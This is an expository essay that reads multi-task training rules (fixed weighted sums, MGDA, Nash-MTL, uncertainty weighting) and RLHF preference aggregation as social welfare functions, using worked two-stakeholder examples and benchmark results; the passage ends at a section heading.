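# Which fairness rule does a multi-task training algorithm apply? Loss balancing read as social choice

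## How a training rule can contain a social welfare function

Multi-task learning trains one machine-learning model to do several things at once. A vision model may have to outline the objects in a picture and estimate how far away they are. A language model may have to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Each aim has its own loss function, called an objective, which gives a number for how badly the model does. Training lowers that number.

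The objectives share one set of parameters, so a change that lowers one loss may raise another, and somebody has to choose a rule for handling these conflicts. Engineers mostly choose on practical grounds, such as speed or benchmark averages. That seems fine when the tasks are finding outlines and estimating distances, since nobody is harmed if distance estimation gets lower priority. It is less obviously fine when each loss represents the preferences of a stakeholder, which may be a person or a group, because the rule then determines whose preferences are sacrificed and by how much. Social choice theory, a field between economics and philosophy, studies rules for making such tradeoffs. One of its main tools is the social welfare function, which combines everyone's utility levels into one score and ranks outcomes by it.

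In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models, annotators compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such training treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If annotators actually have different preferences, fitting one reward to all of them aggregates those preferences by a rule that nobody openly chose. Under idealized conditions (unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the reward), this rule is close to the Borda count, a voting method that scores an answer by how often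 people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. One approach is to give each set of preferences its own dataset and loss, then combine the losses explicitly. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) do this with DPO in *MGDA-Decoupled*. They argue that weights set in advance can be procedurally unfair because they tend to favor objectives that are easy to optimize or well represented in the data. Their objectives are qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness and honesty, rather than the preferences of different people. The same mathematics can be applied to people's preferences, but that use needs a moral defense as well as a technical one.

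### Two stakeholders and one model

Suppose a model has only two parameters, so it is a point in a plane. Stakeholder A's ideal model is at (0, 0) and stakeholder B's is at (10, 0). Each stakeholder's loss is half the squared distance between the model and their ideal. Training starts at (2, 5), where A's loss is (2² + 5²)/2 = 14.5 and B's is (8² + 5²)/2 = 44.5, so B starts much worse off.

The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves against it in small steps. With these losses, the gradient is the arrow from the ideal to the model, which at the start is (2, 5) for A and (−8, 5) for B. Suppose a training step uses only A's gradient, with a step size of 0.1. The model moves from (2, 5) to (1.8, 4.5). A's loss falls by 2.755, and B's also falls, by 0.755, because both stakeholders do better when the second parameter shrinks.

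Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, which means the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. At the start, the gradients of A and B do not conflict, because their inner product is 2 × (−8) + 5 × 5 = 9 and the angle is about 80 degrees. At (4, 2), the gradients are (4, 2) and (−6, 2) and their inner product is −20, so a small step that uses only A's gradient raises B's loss.

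An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. In the example, the Pareto optimal points are those on the straight line between the two ideals. Moving the model from any other point to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ideals, while on the line A can gain only at B's expense. A Pareto optimal result can therefore be described by one number x between 0 and 10, with a loss of x²/2 for A and (10 − x)²/2 for B. Rules that choose Pareto optimal results can disagree only about x.

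Training algorithms use only local slopes, so their theory relies on a weaker condition than Pareto optimality. A point is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the gradients is zero, with weights that are nonnegative and sum to one. No small step from there helps every objective. On the line, the two gradients (x, 0) and (x − 10, 0) point in opposite directions, and weights of (10 − x)/10 for A and x/10 for B cancel them. Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) notes that the converse holds if all the losses are strictly convex, that is, bowl-shaped. The losses in the example are strictly convex but those of neural networks are not, so a real training run can stop at a Pareto stationary point even when another point would be better for every objective.

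### Where the rule sits

Most training algorithms for several objectives fit one template. At each step the algorithm computes a direction

d = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₘgₘ

from the gradients g₁ to gₘ and moves the parameters by −ηd, where η is the step size. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, sort the methods by where the weights λ come from. Loss balancing derives them from the loss values and costs about as much as ordinary training. Gradient balancing derives the direction from the gradients themselves, which is considerably more expensive, since the algorithm needs a separate backward pass through the network for every objective. The methods that Vári-Kakas and colleagues compare differ in nothing except the weights.

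Weights set the exchange rate between losses. If λ is the same for A and B, lowering A's loss by one unit counts as much as lowering B's by one unit. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) explain in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that equal weights are not neutral, because any objective that optimizes an unweighted average, including ordinary accuracy, already implies a choice about how to distribute value among people. If the weights change from step to step, the exchange rate changes too, and it takes some work to find out what principle, if any, determines the changes.

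### Three welfare functions

Three welfare functions matter most here. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the parties' utilities. Egalitarian welfare is the smallest utility, so that an outcome is as good as the position of whoever does worst in it. Nash welfare is the product of the parties' gains over a disagreement point, which is what each of them would get if bargaining failed. Three possible outcomes, with a disagreement point of zero for both parties, are enough to separate them:

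| Utilities of A and B | Sum | Minimum | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 12) | 14 | 2 | 24 |
| (4, 8) | 12 | 4 | 32 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 25 |

Each function ranks a different outcome first. The sum ranks (2, 12) first, since moving to (4, 8) lowers B's gain by four units and raises A's by only two. The minimum ranks (5, 5) first because the smaller gain is highest there, and it ignores how much B loses in getting there. The product ranks (4, 8) first because it depends on proportional changes. Moving from (2, 12) to (4, 8) doubles A's gain and cuts B's by a third, which raises the product. Moving on to (5, 5) raises A's gain by a quarter and cuts B's by three eighths, which lowers it.

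Pareto optimality cannot decide among the three outcomes, because none of them is better than another for both parties. For this reason, as Rosenfeld and Xu describe, welfare economists separate the question of how to reach a Pareto optimal state from the question of which one is desirable. The three functions belong to a single family of averages, and Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that a small move within that family sometimes produces a dramatically different policy.

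*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from human feedback. Half of a population assigns three alternatives the rewards 1, ½ and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, ½ and 1. If the developer pools everyone's comparisons, each pair of alternatives splits fifty-fifty, so a single reward model has no basis for choosing and may by chance favor the alternative that half the population likes least. If the developer instead learns the two sets of rewards separately and picks the alternative with the highest minimum or product, the middle one wins and both halves get ½. Maximizing the sum would not single it out, because the rewards for each alternative total 1. Learning the groups' rewards separately makes a principled choice possible, but which alternative is chosen still depends on the welfare function.

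### From losses to utilities

Training lowers losses, while welfare functions rank utilities, so reading a training rule as a welfare function requires a translation that involves three choices.

**Level or gain.** A stakeholder's utility could be its level, the final loss with the sign reversed, or its gain, the amount by which training has lowered the loss. In the running example, the result x = 4 leaves A with a loss of 8 and B with a loss of 18, so B is worse off by level. But A has gained 6.5 since the start and B has gained 26.5, so A is worse off by gain. An egalitarian would therefore move x toward B's ideal if utility is the level, and toward A's if it is the gain. The choice doesn't affect a utilitarian's ranking, because the starting losses add the same constant to every total.

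Maximizing the product of reversed losses would favor no training at all. Reversed losses are negative, so two of them multiply to a positive number, which is about 645 at the untrained starting point and only 144 at x = 4. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, argues more generally that machine learning offers no clearly neutral way to convert loss into utility. Cousins also shows that minimizing an aggregate of losses is in general a different problem from maximizing the welfare of reversed losses, except when the aggregate is the sum or the minimum. Minimizing the product of the original losses does not solve the problem either. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) counts the geometric mean, which is the Nash case, as a valid way to aggregate utilities but not losses, for which the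 valid averages run from the ordinary mean up to the maximum.

Gains need a baseline, and the natural one is the model's starting point, so where the model starts has a real effect on which results count as gains. A gains only if x is below √29 (about 5.39), and B gains only if x is above 10 − √89 (about 0.57). B starts so far from its ideal that almost any result is an improvement for B, so the range in which both gain lies mostly on A's side of the line.

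**Units.** Suppose A's utilities in the table were measured on a finer scale, making them ten times as large. The outcomes become (20, 12), (40, 8) and (50, 5). The sum now ranks (50, 5) first and the minimum ranks (20, 12) first, so each rule picks the outcome the other picked before. The product still ranks the middle outcome first, because the change multiplies every product by ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains what the other two rules require. Utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum, needs units that mean the same for everyone but no common zero. Maximin, which ranks them by the minimum, needs comparable levels, so it must make sense to say that A is worse off than B.

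Losses rarely have either. An engineer who sums a loss over the words of an answer instead of averaging it changes its units, probably without thinking about fairness.

Ranking by the product does not depend on the units of utility, but it does depend on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every utility in the table while keeping the disagreement point at zero changes the products to 264, 252 and 225, which moves (2, 12) from last place to first. Human comparisons cannot determine the zero because, in the standard statistical model, the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. Adding a constant to all rewards leaves those chances unchanged. Zhong and colleagues set the constant by assumption and acknowledge that a different one may lead to a different welfare-maximizing policy.

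Gradient balancing methods choose each update based on the gains from a single step. For a small step, the gain of objective i is approximately η times the inner product of gᵢ and d. (For the step that used A's gradient alone, this formula predicts gains of 2.9 and 0.9, while the true values are 2.755 and 0.755.) Hu and colleagues show that several well-known algorithms choose d to maximize some function of these one-step gains, with a penalty or limit on step length. Maximizing the sum gives equal weighting, maximizing the minimum gives MGDA, and maximizing the product gives Nash-MTL.

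These are the same three welfare functions, but here they rank single steps, while stakeholders have to live with the finished model. A rule for single steps measures gains from the model's current position, so a stakeholder who has gained at each of the last thousand steps has the same claim on the next one as a stakeholder who has gained nothing. Fair steps may or may not add up to a fair result, and the convergence theorems do not settle which. Hu and colleagues prove that a broad class of such rules approaches Pareto stationarity, which in the example means reaching the line, but not at any particular x. Chen and colleagues list the lack of control over the final position as a limitation of both loss balancing and gradient balancing. Similarly, Halpern and colleagues point out that in RLHF a reward model can satisfy a desirable aggregation property while the policy trained on it does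 not. To judge fairness to people, it therefore seems right to evaluate the final result and treat the step rule as a means of reaching it.

Even "final result" is ambiguous when the model's behavior is random, as when a language model samples its answers. Suppose a policy gives A and B utilities of (9, 1) in half of its runs and (1, 9) in the other half. Each gets 5 on average, so the product of the averages is 25, but the product in any single run is 9. Kim and colleagues treat both calculations as legitimate. The single-run calculation suits a policy that people encounter once, and the calculation from averages suits one they use repeatedly.

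When the rule is a sum with fixed weights, scoring the individual steps is largely equivalent to scoring the finished model, because the gains from each step add up to the total gain over the run.

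## Fixed weighted sums: utilitarianism with weights set in advance

The simplest way to train on several objectives is to choose a weight wᵢ for each loss before training starts and let gradient descent lower

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₘLₘ.

Linear scalarization trains a model to minimize a weighted sum of task losses, with the weights fixed in advance. Lowering this sum is the same as raising the weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities, whether those are levels or gains. The rule it aims to apply is therefore weighted utilitarianism over final losses, though descent in a neural network may not reach the best point.

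In the running example, A's loss has weight w and B's has weight 1 − w. On the line between the two ideals, the weighted sum is wx²/2 + (1 − w)(10 − x)²/2, which is lowest at x = 10(1 − w). Equal weights give x = 5 and a loss of 12.5 for each stakeholder. These losses are equal because the two loss functions have the same shape. If B's loss were the whole squared distance instead of half of it, the same weights would give x ≈ 6.7. Although the original losses are equal at x = 5, the gains are far from equal, at 2 for A and 32 for B.

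The path to x = 5 shows the utilitarian tradeoff. With both weights set to 1 and a step size of 0.1, four steps bring A's loss down from 14.5 to about 9.2 and B's from 44.5 to about 21.5. After that, A's loss rises to 12.5 while B's falls to the same value. This is an improvement by the utilitarian rule because B's loss falls by about 9 and A's rises by only about 3.3, so the equally weighted sum is lower.

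### Harsanyi's theorem and the meaning of the weights

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, observes that the classical utilitarians offered almost no argument for adding utilities rather than combining them in some other way. The economist John Harsanyi tried to supply one with his aggregation theorem, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Someone's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory if, roughly, they rank lotteries consistently and without sudden jumps, and a preference between two lotteries survives when both are mixed with the same third lottery. There is then a utility function, called a von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility function, whose expected value ranks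 the lotteries in the same order.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the theorem with three conditions:

- Each individual's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms.
- The preferences of a social observer, who ranks lotteries on behalf of everyone, obey them too.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

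It follows that the observer's VNM utility v is a weighted sum of the individuals' VNM utilities plus a constant, v = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ + b. If the observer also prefers any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be chosen to be positive. The idea of the proof is that the third condition makes the observer's ranking depend only on the list of individual expected utilities, and the axioms require the value of a mixture of two lotteries to be the corresponding average of their values. Together, these requirements imply that the observer's value is a linear function of the list.

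Language models sample their answers, so a developer who compares them is comparing lotteries. A developer who accepts the three conditions and the stronger Pareto requirement has to use some weighted sum, because the other two welfare functions violate at least one of these requirements. The policy from the previous section gives A and B utilities of (9, 1) in half of its runs and (1, 9) in the rest. Scoring each run by its minimum ranks this policy below a guaranteed (4, 4), although both stakeholders expect 5 from it and prefer it. Taking the minimum of the two averages avoids that result but breaks the axioms, because a mixture of two equally bad outcomes now ranks above both of them. Fleurbaey and Mongin mention that Peter Diamond doubted in 1967 whether a social observer should obey the axioms at all, and a coin flip between A and B does seem fairer than favoring A.

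The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the theorem's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. Sen wrote that the theorem yields "only linearity." Part of the problem is comparing utility between people. Preferences over lotteries fix a person's VNM utility only up to a choice of unit and zero. Doubling all of A's utility numbers and halving A's weight leaves the observer's ranking unchanged. The claim that A and B have equal weight therefore has no ethical content until somebody specifies how large a change for A matches a given change for B, and the theorem provides no way to do that.

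The other part of the objection arises even for one person. VNM utility describes choices under risk and need not measure how well someone's life goes. Suppose each person's well-being is e raised to the power of their VNM utility. Then ranking outcomes by the sum of VNM utilities is the same as ranking them by the product of well-being levels, since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The same ranking would be utilitarian on the VNM scale and closer to Nash welfare on the well-being scale.

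There are two main replies. Greaves argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to a precise quantity. On this view, Harsanyi was entitled to make the notion precise by using VNM utility, and the dispute is mostly about words. Fleurbaey and Mongin start from an independent measure of well-being and a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by its sum across people. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical assumptions, they prove that the independent measure must then match VNM utility, apart from the choice of unit and zero point, and that any other observer who meets the conditions must maximize a weighted sum of people's well-being on that measure.

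Both replies deal with the problem about one person's scale, but neither establishes equal weights. Greaves accepts the objection that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin call the possibly unequal weights a weakness from the utilitarian point of view. I think the weights are the part that matters for training, since an engineer has to choose a number to multiply each loss by.

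Alignment work that appeals to Harsanyi needs a way to compare different people's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) targets the average utility of a population and cites Harsanyi in support. It gets a common unit of utility by assuming that every user's choices contain the same amount of random noise. If some people are more decisive than others, the model will treat their decisiveness as strength of preference.

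### Weights that nobody chose

Even an engineer who never chooses task weights ends up with some, for example from the amount of data for each task. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) set the weights in their translation experiments purely by sampling. If 30 percent of the training examples come from one task, that task has a weight of 0.3 in the expected loss. Their English–French dataset has about 40.9 million examples and their English–Romanian dataset about 610,000, so sampling the two in proportion to size would give English–French a weight of 0.985.

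The same arithmetic applies to groups of annotators. If A's group supplies nine tenths of the comparisons in the running example and training averages over comparisons, the result is x = 1, with losses of 0.5 for A and 40.5 for B. A utilitarian could defend this if A's group also contains nine tenths of the people. If A's group just had more time to label data, the weights reflect participation, which is hard to defend as a measure of moral importance. Equal numbers of comparisons do not guarantee equal influence either. Aouad and colleagues show, for normally distributed data, that fitting one reward model to pooled comparisons gives less weight to users with strong, consistent preferences.

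The scale of the losses is another source. On Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, the loss for labeling the parts of the image is about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best tradeoffs on new images came from models trained with a weight below 0.2 on the labeling loss. With equal nominal weights, labeling would have dominated simply because of the units of its loss.

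Gradient size also affects how fast each loss falls. At the start of the running example, A's gradient has length 5.4 and B's has length 9.4, so the first step of the plain sum lowers B's loss by about 9.1 and A's by 3.1. If training runs to the end, the final result depends only on the weights and the shapes of the losses. But engineers often stop training early to avoid overfitting, and then the objective with the larger gradients may have received most of the improvement. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, compared 19 sets of fixed weights and found that the better ones tended to make the weighted gradients similar in size.

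Developers of language models also use fixed weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that existing work on training language models with several rewards combines them with either fixed weights or hand-written rules. One of their baselines for mathematical problems gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and conciseness and clarity 0.25 each. Every reward there is either 0 or 1, so one more correct answer is worth two more clear ones. Published weights would be much less informative if the rewards had different, undisclosed scales. These weights also rank qualities of an answer without specifying whose view of accuracy or clarity the rewards represent.

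### Outcomes that no weights can reach

In the running example, changing w from 0 to 1 moves the result through every Pareto optimal point because both losses are convex. Without convexity, a weighted sum can miss some Pareto optimal outcomes no matter which weights the engineer chooses.

Suppose only three models are available, with losses for A and B of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). All three are Pareto optimal. With weight w on A's loss and 1 − w on B's, the weighted sums are 10(1 − w), 6 and 10w. The middle model has the lowest sum only if w is both below 0.4 and above 0.6, which is impossible. An engineer who wants the compromise therefore cannot get it by adjusting the weights, because the minimum is always at one of the extremes. Geometrically, minimizing a weighted sum means sliding a straight line toward lower losses until it last touches the set of achievable outcomes, and that last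 contact is never at a point inside a dent in the set's boundary.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that such dents arise even in linear networks with one shared layer and a separate output for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best loss at once. If it has fewer, the tasks compete for capacity. With a single shared unit, the achievable outcomes form several curved surfaces, and balanced outcomes can lie in the valleys where these surfaces meet.

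For that case they also derive a condition under which weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front, the set of Pareto optimal outcomes. Roughly, it must be possible to flip the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks, so the condition can fail only with three or more. If the predictions are drawn independently from a symmetric distribution, the probability that the condition holds shrinks very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

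They tested this on SARCOS, a robotics dataset, with three tasks that violate the condition. They trained 100,000 models with randomly chosen task weights. The results clustered near the corners and edges of the Pareto front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which maximizes the smallest one-step gain, reached a balanced point in the middle. This is an advantage over weighted sums, but the network was linear and its shared layer had only one unit. The theory covers only shared layers with one unit or with one unit fewer than the number of tasks, so it is unclear how often large networks have the same problem.

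Choosing between models at random removes the dents. Suppose a developer flips a coin for each query and uses the (0, 10) model on heads and the (10, 0) model on tails. Each stakeholder then has an expected loss of 5, which is better for both than the 6 from the compromise model. The developer can reach every point on the line between two outcomes by mixing the models in other proportions, so the set of achievable expected losses is convex. Hu, Xian and colleagues use this argument to show that weighted sums can reach every Pareto optimal point once randomized networks are allowed.

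The same holds for the expected utilities of a language model if the developer can choose any probability distribution over answers or randomize between trained models. Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights are inadequate for language models because the relation between parameters and rewards is highly non-convex. This non-convexity can make good points hard to find by gradient descent, but whether any weights could in principle pick out a point depends on the shape of the set of achievable outcomes.

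Randomization only partly solves the fairness problem. With equal weights, the coin flip has a total expected loss of 10, and so does using the (0, 10) model every time, so the weighted sum ranks the coin flip and always favoring A equally. The coin flip is also fair only in expectation, because on each query one stakeholder gets a loss of 10. This matters most for people who use the model only once.

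### Plain sums against specialized methods

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers proposed many methods that adjust weights or gradients during training, and usually reported that the methods outperformed fixed weighted sums. Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on those reports.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared the plain sum, with every weight equal to 1, with five specialized methods, including MGDA and PCGrad. PCGrad removes from each task's gradient the part that opposes another task's gradient. The benchmarks were recognizing two overlapping digits, classifying 40 attributes of faces in the CelebA dataset, interpreting the street scenes of Cityscapes, and controlling a simulated robot on 10 or 50 tasks. No method consistently beat the plain sum, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. On CelebA,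 PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. On the 50 robot tasks, training with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA took more than a week.

Their explanation is that the specialized methods work partly by preventing overfitting, which ordinary techniques such as early stopping do with less computation. But the CelebA comparison used only three runs per method, which could hide modest differences. The sum was also not entirely plain in the robot experiments, because the researchers normalized the rewards, which amounts to choosing the units in which the tasks are added.

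Xin and colleagues varied the weights instead of fixing them at 1, and traced the curve of tradeoffs that weighted sums can achieve. For each pair of translation tasks, they trained 54 models, combining nine sampling rates with six learning rates, and used a small network so that the tasks would interfere. MGDA, PCGrad and the other specialized methods matched the weighted-sum curve or did worse. In most runs, the weights these methods assigned barely changed during training. For English to Romanian and French, a fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave better results on new text in both languages than any specialized method.

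Their ranking of the specialized methods depended on how they weighted the tasks in the evaluation. MGDA came out ahead of PCGrad when French counted for 90 percent of the score, and behind it when French and Chinese counted equally. The methods had reached different points on the same curve, so which was best depended on how much each language should matter. The experiments covered only supervised learning, and the translation tests used two tasks at a time, the case where the linear theory predicts no trouble for weighted sums. Hu, Xian and colleagues do not dispute the findings, but they point out that no existing theory explains why weighted sums do so well in modern networks.

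Later work supports tuned weights more than equal ones. Yang and colleagues tried 20 fixed weightings on each of three vision datasets and compared the best with specialized methods. The table gives the average percentage drop in performance relative to separate models for each task, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | NuScenes | Cityscapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14 | 10.62 | 0.97 |
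| Best of 20 fixed weightings | −0.44 | −1.42 | −6.73 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.95 | 5.69 | −3.06 |
| MGDA | 5.57 | 22.88 | 0.11 |
| PCGrad | 4.41 | 10.07 | −1.04 |
| AutoScale | −0.37 | −0.03 | −5.67 |

AutoScale adjusts the weights during the first fifth of training and then keeps them fixed. The version in the table chooses weights that keep the combined gradients numerically stable. It comes close to the searched weights in one run, while the search needs 20.

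On Cityscapes, the gap between equal and searched weights is larger than most of the gaps between algorithms, so choosing the weights well can matter more than choosing the method. But the comparison favors the searched weights, because they are the best of 20 attempts and the metric is an average across tasks, which is what a utilitarian would use. When only the tasks that got worse are counted, the searched weights do worse on NYUv2 than FairGrad, a specialized method. They caused a total decline of 3.29 percent, compared with 1.04 percent for FairGrad.

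### The choice of algorithm as a choice of weights

If a specialized method ends at a point that some weighted sum also reaches, the weights of that sum describe its result. In the running example, any method that stops at x = 4 gives the same result as a sum with weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A developer can compute the weights that make the gradients cancel at any Pareto stationary point. Switching algorithms then largely means switching weights without stating them. Stakeholders who would object to a written policy of counting A's loss one and a half times as much as B's have the same reason to object to an algorithm that produces this result.

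The equivalence holds for a particular result, but the underlying principles still differ. Suppose a third person joins with the same ideal as B. A sum that gives each person a weight of 1 moves from x = 5 to x ≈ 6.7, because two people now gain from each step toward B's ideal. A rule that minimizes the largest loss stays at x = 5. A weighted sum can reproduce that answer only if the two people who share an ideal each get a weight of 1/2.

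## Uncertainty weighting: more weight for whoever is already well served

Searching for good fixed weights takes many training runs. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, proposed learning the weights during training instead. Their network labels the parts of a street scene, separates one car from the next and estimates depth. The losses for these tasks come in different units. Uncertainty weighting learns a noise level for each task and gives noisier tasks less weight.

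### From noise levels to weights

The method starts from a statistical model of the data. It assumes that the correct answer y equals the network's prediction f plus random noise, which follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation s. Each objective has its own s, which stays the same for every input. The probability density of an answer is then proportional to

(1/s) exp(−(y − f)²/(2s²)).

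Maximum likelihood training looks for the predictions and noise levels that make the observed answers most probable. This is the same as minimizing the negative logarithm of the density, which, averaged over the data and apart from a constant, is

L/(2s²) + log s,

where L is the mean squared error. With several objectives, the method adds up one such expression for each. The first term gives the objective a weight of 1/(2s²), so a higher noise level means a lower weight. The second term prevents training from making s enormous and ignoring the data. For classification, Kendall and colleagues derive a similar expression by approximation.

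For a given loss, the best noise level is the one at which the derivative with respect to s, −L/s³ + 1/s, equals zero. This gives s² = L and a weight of 1/(2L). Substituting s² = L into the expression gives 1/2 + (log L)/2. If the noise levels stay at their best values, the method therefore minimizes

log L₁ + log L₂ + … + log Lₘ,

which is the logarithm of the product of the losses.

In *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024) derive these best noise levels and compute the weights directly from the losses instead of learning them. They also point out that weighting each loss by its inverse gives the same gradient as taking its logarithm. Without modeling noise, *MultiNet++* (2019) arrived at the same objective by proposing to minimize the geometric mean of the losses.

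### Why this is not Nash bargaining

Since Nash welfare is also a product, the two rules are easy to confuse. But Nash welfare multiplies what the parties have gained, and uncertainty weighting multiplies the losses they still have. Suppose two stakeholders both start with a loss of 3, and training could bring their losses to (1, 1) or to (2, 0.4):

| | (1, 1) | (2, 0.4) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
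| Sum of losses | 2 | 2.4 | (1, 1) |
| Largest loss | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| Product of gains | 4 | 2.6 | (1, 1) |
| Product of losses | 1 | 0.8 | (2, 0.4) |

All three standard welfare functions favor (1, 1). Only the product of losses favors the other outcome, which has a higher total loss and a higher maximum loss. The product of gains would favor (1, 1) whenever both tasks start from the same loss and that loss is above 2.

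A rule that maximizes the product of gains weights each stakeholder in proportion to one divided by their gain, so whoever has gained least counts most. Uncertainty weighting uses one divided by the remaining loss. If utility is the loss with its sign reversed, this gives the most weight to whoever is best off. At losses of (2, 0.4), the weights are 0.25 and 1.25, so lowering the second stakeholder's loss by 0.1 outweighs raising the first's by nearly 0.5. Moving from (1, 1) to (1.6, 0.4) also improves the objective, although the total loss stays the same and the losses become unequal. A utilitarian would be indifferent to that change, and an egalitarian would oppose it.

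Economists who study how to divide burdens recommend the opposite. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) considers how to divide items that everyone dislikes, such as household chores. It suggests choosing, among the efficient divisions that burden everyone, the one that *maximizes* the product of the burdens. In its example with two people and three chores, this gives each person a burden of 1.5. The paper notes that minimizing the product would instead make it zero. In the example, giving all three chores to the second person would do this, with burdens of 0 and 4.

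Ban and Ji (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, define a family of fairness rules on one-step gains that includes all three standard welfare functions. They list uncertainty weighting separately, as a heuristic for reweighting tasks. Listing it separately seems right, since no rule in their family gives a stakeholder more weight for having gained more.

### Winner takes all in the running example

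On the line between A's and B's ideals, the product of the losses is x²(10 − x)²/4. It is zero at both ends and highest at x = 5, the point that minimizes the equally weighted sum. Minimizing the product therefore gives one stakeholder everything, and the starting point determines which one.

At (2, 5), the losses are 14.5 and 44.5, so A's loss gets about three times as much weight as B's. With small steps and weights kept at their optimum, both losses fall at first, and B's reaches about 36. But as A's loss approaches zero, A's weight grows without limit. The run ends at A's ideal, x = 0, with losses of 0 and 50, so B is worse off than with the untrained model. A run starting from (8, 5) would have ended at B's ideal instead. Learning the noise levels slowly, from equal initial values, delays this result but doesn't change it.

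Real losses rarely reach zero, which makes the outcome less extreme. If unavoidable errors add 8 to both losses, the run from (2, 5) ends at x = 2, a lopsided compromise with losses of 10 and 40. The method is therefore sensitive to where zero is on the loss scale. With a fixed weighted sum, the added constant wouldn't change the result, because its gradient is zero.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues observed a similar feedback on the 40 face attributes of CelebA. Within the first 20 passes through the data, the attribute "wearing hat" received about 14 percent of the total weight and "male" about 9 percent, compared with 2.5 percent each under equal weighting. The training losses of most attributes fell almost to zero. For "bald," another heavily weighted attribute, the loss on new images was lowest after five passes and then rose. The extra weight went into memorizing the training images, so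 it did not help even this task.

### What the method gets right

Multiplying a loss by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that optimal uncertainty weights cancel out any constant rescaling of a loss. This is an advantage over fixed weights. Doubling B's loss shifted the result of the equally weighted sum, but it would not affect uncertainty weighting. This property may also help explain why uncertainty weighting did much better than the plain sum when Ban and Ji trained a network to predict 11 molecular properties measured on different scales.

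The version that learns its noise levels has this advantage only in part, because the levels take time to adjust. Kirchdorfer and colleagues multiplied the three losses of an indoor-scene dataset by 10,000, 0.1 and 1. With learned noise levels, a small network went from about matching separate models to performing 42 percent worse on average. With directly computed weights, the rescaling did no harm. The test used one random seed, and the drop was much smaller in larger networks. Subedi (2026), in *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch*, found a milder decline on synthetic data, from a score of 0.780 to 0.637 when the losses grew a thousandfold. Until the noise levels adjust, the method behaves more like a weighted sum whose weights depend on how the engineer initialized them.

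Giving noisy data less weight is also sound statistics in the right setting. Suppose two thermometers in the same room read 20 and 22 degrees, and the second's errors have four times the variance of the first's. The best estimate gives the second reading a quarter of the first's weight, which yields 20.4 degrees. *Multi-Task Learning for Visual Scene Understanding* (2022) explains that the same principle automatically reduces the influence of tasks with noisy annotations. This helps keep them from spoiling the features that the other tasks share.

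But the thermometers measure the same temperature, while A and B want different things. If B's answers are erratic, the developer knows less about B's ideal, which is a reason to collect more data from B, but A's ideal doesn't become a better guess about what B wants.

### Poor service that looks like noise

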